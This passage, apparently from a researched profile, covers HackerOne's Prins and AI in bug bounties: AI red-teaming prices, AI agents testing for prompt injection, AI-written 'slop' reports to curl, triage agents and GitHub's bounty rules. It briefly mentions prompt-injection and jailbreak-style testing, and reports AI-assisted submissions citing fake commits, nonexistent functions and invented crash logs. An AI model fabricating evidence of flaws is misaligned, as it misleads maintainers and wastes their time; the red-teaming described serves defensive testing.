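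The current guide also recommends different ways of paying for security and safety problems. In one sample price list, a hacker who uses an AI assistant to take over another person's account earns $7,000. For safety problems, the company recommends a fixed price per flag, such as $250 for getting an image generator to show blood, because there may be many ways to do it. Programmers can often fix a security flaw by changing some code, while many safety problems require the customer to retrain the model.

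The largest change is that AI now does some of the testing. On 18 March 2026, HackerOne launched AI agents that attack a customer's application over several steps to check whether prompt injection can expose data or misuse a tool (HackerOne, 2026). Human researchers confirm the results. Prins and Tang had recommended a similar mix of people and automated tools the year before, although the launch announcement quotes Aggarwal, the chief product officer, not Prins. CSET had warned that automation saves time on repeated tests but can't settle what should count as a failure. HackerOne still has people decide this, in a workshop with the customer before testing begins.

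The company justified the launch with a 540% rise in valid prompt injection reports over a year. Part of the rise came from growth in the number of customer programmes that let hackers test AI, which HackerOne says increased by 270% to 1,121 in 2025. There were about 6.4 times as many reports from 3.7 times as many programmes, so reports per programme rose by around 70%.

### Oversight, alignment and regulation

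Prins's writing about HackerOne's own AI is the closest he has come to addressing AI governance. In *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, Singh and Prins (2026) promise that the company will log what its agents decide and why, require human approval by default for consequential steps such as paying a bounty, and not train language models on confidential data from customers or researchers. Prins had earlier required similar human review for other people's AI tools in *Welcome, Hackbots*, which says a human expert must confirm each vulnerability before submitting it.

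Prins does not appear to have written or said anything about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), catastrophic risks from AI, or what governments should require of AI companies. He and his co-authors mention Biden's order in the playbook, along with action by California and the G7, but only as reasons to test. In *AI Security & Safety*, which Prins did not sign, HackerOne offers to find "alignment failures". The company seems to mean something fairly modest by this, since the "misaligned outputs" it lists among its findings include a chatbot that recommends a competitor's products or gives a refund by mistake.

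## AI-written bug reports and AI tools on the platform

Hackers on HackerOne now use language models to look for vulnerabilities and to write up what they find. Some of the resulting reports are AI slop, which looks plausible but describes no real vulnerability. In *Beyond the Noise*, a post on HackerOne's blog, Prins wrote that the platform was getting more AI-assisted reports: "Some are excellent. Others are… less helpful." He said most customers weren't seeing a drop in quality, and credited this to how HackerOne had built its platform, especially triage.

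More than 85% of programmes used the company's triage service, and Prins said it spared these customers from dealing with flaws that a model had made up. He probably wrote his undated post between 22 July and October 2025. In it, he describes Hai Triage, the AI-assisted version that HackerOne (2025) launched on 22 July, as new, and mentions unfinished work on an agent to guide hackers through writing a report, apparently the one HackerOne launched in October.

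His claim could be true even if the platform receives far more junk, because customers would still see steady quality if HackerOne's analysts removed the false reports during triage. It also gives little reassurance to programmes that check their own reports.

### What a false report costs

Curl is a free, open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices run it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how much time false reports take up. Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. A report that someone can generate in minutes could therefore take the team between 1.5 and 12 hours of combined work. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time.

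About 20% of curl's reports in the first half of 2025 were AI slop, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. The team therefore rejected about 19 reports for each genuine one, which comes to at least 28 hours of work. People wrote many of the bad reports themselves, although Stenberg suspected some of these people had used AI too.

Report 3125832 on Stenberg's list of slop described a supposed exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. According to CyberInsider, it cited fake commit hashes (identifiers for particular changes to a program's code) and versions of components that didn't exist. Curl's developers could not reproduce the flaw. The same account seems to have sent similar reports to other organisations, some of which paid.

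In his slides for a 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg analyzed an AI slop report about a flaw in a function that did not exist. It also included a debugger session showing a crash that never happened. Such a session used to be decent evidence that the reporter had at least seen something go wrong, but now someone has to check it.

Stenberg found that the threat of losing reputation points on HackerOne discouraged this only among experienced users, since a newcomer could open another account the following week.

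### Volume and quality in 2026

Curl stopped paying bounties and left HackerOne on 1 February 2026. It asked people to report flaws through GitHub or by email instead, but this worked less well than expected, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without bounties. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and the slop had stopped being a problem. Curl was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, about three times the mid-2025 share and at least as high as in 2024.

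Ending bounty payments may have removed the motive for sending junk reports, but AI tools were also getting better. In a poll that Stenberg calls unscientific, developers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all dropped bounties at once, so better tools probably explain part of the change.

HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd fared very differently in March, when its submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. This suggests that bounties still attracted junk reports after AI tools had improved.

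HackerOne received 46,947 reports that month, 76% more than a year earlier, according to Rice (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. The share that was valid held steady at roughly 25%. These figures imply the following change:

| | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | about 26,700 | 46,947 |
| Valid | about 6,700 | about 11,700 |
| Not valid | about 20,000 | about 35,200 |

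Prins was therefore right that quality had not fallen, at least on average. But HackerOne and its customers had to deal with about 15,000 more invalid reports in a month than a year earlier. Most reports were already invalid, though, when HackerOne introduced its reputation scores, long before language models could write bug reports.

In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that HackerOne saw AI slop in the past but that it does not explain the 76% rise. A platform-wide average can still hide a bad year for one programme, as curl's 2025 figures show. HackerOne also had a commercial reason to publish these numbers, since it used them to promote a new validation product in a Business Wire release (2026).

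### New rules at curl and GitHub

Curl's difficulty now is that most of the reports are true. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months and that every one involved AI. He no longer calls them slop because they are typically accurate, though far too long. In his weekly email of 24 October, he described about ten new reports a day.

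Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, and only those of high or critical severity stay private on HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. HackerOne therefore now has a much smaller part in curl's programme. Attackers can read about a minor flaw before there is a fix, so curl has in effect given up coordinated disclosure for such flaws. Stenberg accepts this risk in the hope that more people will help check and fix them. He describes the change as a matter of survival for an overloaded team.

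The curl project had signed up for free scanning of open-source code by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and on 5 November it received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

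Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only five belonged in a security programme, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. A filter that catches only invented flaws would have let nearly all of these reports through. Judging a report's importance takes longer, at hours to days per issue according to Stenberg's October slides.

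GitHub, which runs its bounty programme through HackerOne, has kept its bounties but changed who earns the most. In May 2026 it began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and asked people to check AI-assisted findings before sending them in. Then GitHub (2026) set up a permanent invitation-only tier and new prices for reports from 27 July onwards:

| Severity | Public programme | Invited hackers |
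|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Hackers can qualify for the higher bounties with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. The public programme also requires a minimum Signal score, though newcomers who don't meet it can send up to four reports. This is a sensible compromise, but it does little to stop people who keep opening new accounts. A newcomer who reports a serious flaw also earns a quarter of what an invited hacker would get for the same flaw.

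Such rules may also help keep good hackers. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. Shah no longer expects to send original research to programmes that can't distinguish an established researcher from someone with no track record.

### Hai and Prins's part in it

Prins said in Help Net Security's article that "preserving signal quality becomes critical" as AI makes it easier to automate reports, and that HackerOne was helping programmes "filter noise early". Much of that filtering now depends on Hai, the company's AI system.

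On 27 February 2024, HackerOne launched a test version of Hai, an assistant for customers that could explain a vulnerability report, suggest a fix or draft a message to the hacker (HackerOne, 2024). In the announcement, Prins said that AI products "can't be successful without human input". HackerOne gave his title as senior director of product development, so he had returned to product work by then. In December, HackerOne (2024) also quoted him on a feature that summarises trends across a customer's programmes.

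Neither announcement describes what Prins did on Hai. He probably helped shape the product, given his job and his repeated role as its spokesman, but there is no good evidence that he invented it or led the team that built it.

HackerOne's own analysts used Hai from the start, mainly to summarise reports. In *Hai*, a post from launch week, the company said it expected the assistant to eventually make and justify many of the decisions to close invalid and duplicate reports. Hai Triage moved towards this in July 2025, and in October the company turned Hai from a single assistant into a team of AI agents (HackerOne, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) lists four agents, which escalate urgent reports, find duplicates, help hackers write complete reports and compare new findings with old ones.

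According to HackerOne, the agents now filter out duplicate reports and those outside the programme's scope during triage, before human analysts take over. Finding duplicates has become more important because hackers with the same tools tend to find the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said this duplication had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

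In *Beyond the Noise*, Prins quotes a customer whose time to validate a report fell from 20 minutes to five with Hai. This is one customer's account, and it doesn't show whether the decisions were right. The software company Elastic provides a better test. Its HackerOne programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes an AI triage system that the company built itself and that costs about $2 a report. The system's decisions matched those of human reviewers on 85% of about 3,300 past reports.

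At that rate, it would disagree with a human on about 200 of the 1,390 reports. Some disagreements would be harmless, since a person can still reject a bad report that the system lets through. Rejecting a real vulnerability is worse because it might never get a second look. Elastic's result shows that Prins and HackerOne have good reason to keep people involved, although it doesn't measure Hai.

Faster triage also doesn't get vulnerabilities fixed. The increase in AI-assisted reports strengthens Moussouris's objection that organisations start bounty programmes before they can deal with what hackers find. According to Rice's figures, customers fixed only 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier, while reports rose 76%. Rice describes fixing as the bottleneck. But customers seem to prioritise the worst flaws, since the median time to fix a critical one has fallen to under 15 days.

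### What AI finds, and what people still add

AI tools have also found vulnerabilities that people missed for years, even in curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. In June 2026 AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, announced that its analyser had found six new vulnerabilities in curl, including the oldest ever reported in the project. All six have CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They were found during a wave of research that led to 18 CVEs in a single curl release, a record for the project.

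An AI tool built by XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's American leaderboard after reporting 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, attributes this to how the tool checks its findings. XBOW confirms flaws with ordinary code, which gives the same answer each time, instead of relying on a language model's judgment. Prins's rule that a human must confirm an AI tool's findings before submitting them serves the same purpose.

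Sprague argued in November 2026 that people are still better than AI at judging what a flaw means for a particular organisation. She told Zorz that AI is good at finding familiar kinds of bugs but less reliable at finding weaknesses that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. In a HackerOne survey, 72% of researchers named such flaws as their fastest-growing category. Sprague would not predict how long people will keep this advantage.

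She also expects routine findings to pay less as tools make them easier to find. But total payouts to hackers on the platform still rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

Curl's experience partly supports Sprague, since Anthropic's scanner was much better at finding bugs than at identifying which were vulnerabilities. But Stenberg says human reporters are bad at making that distinction too. Curl's own maintainers did it well in November, but they know the software and how others use it. An outside hacker may have to learn both from scratch, as an AI tool does.
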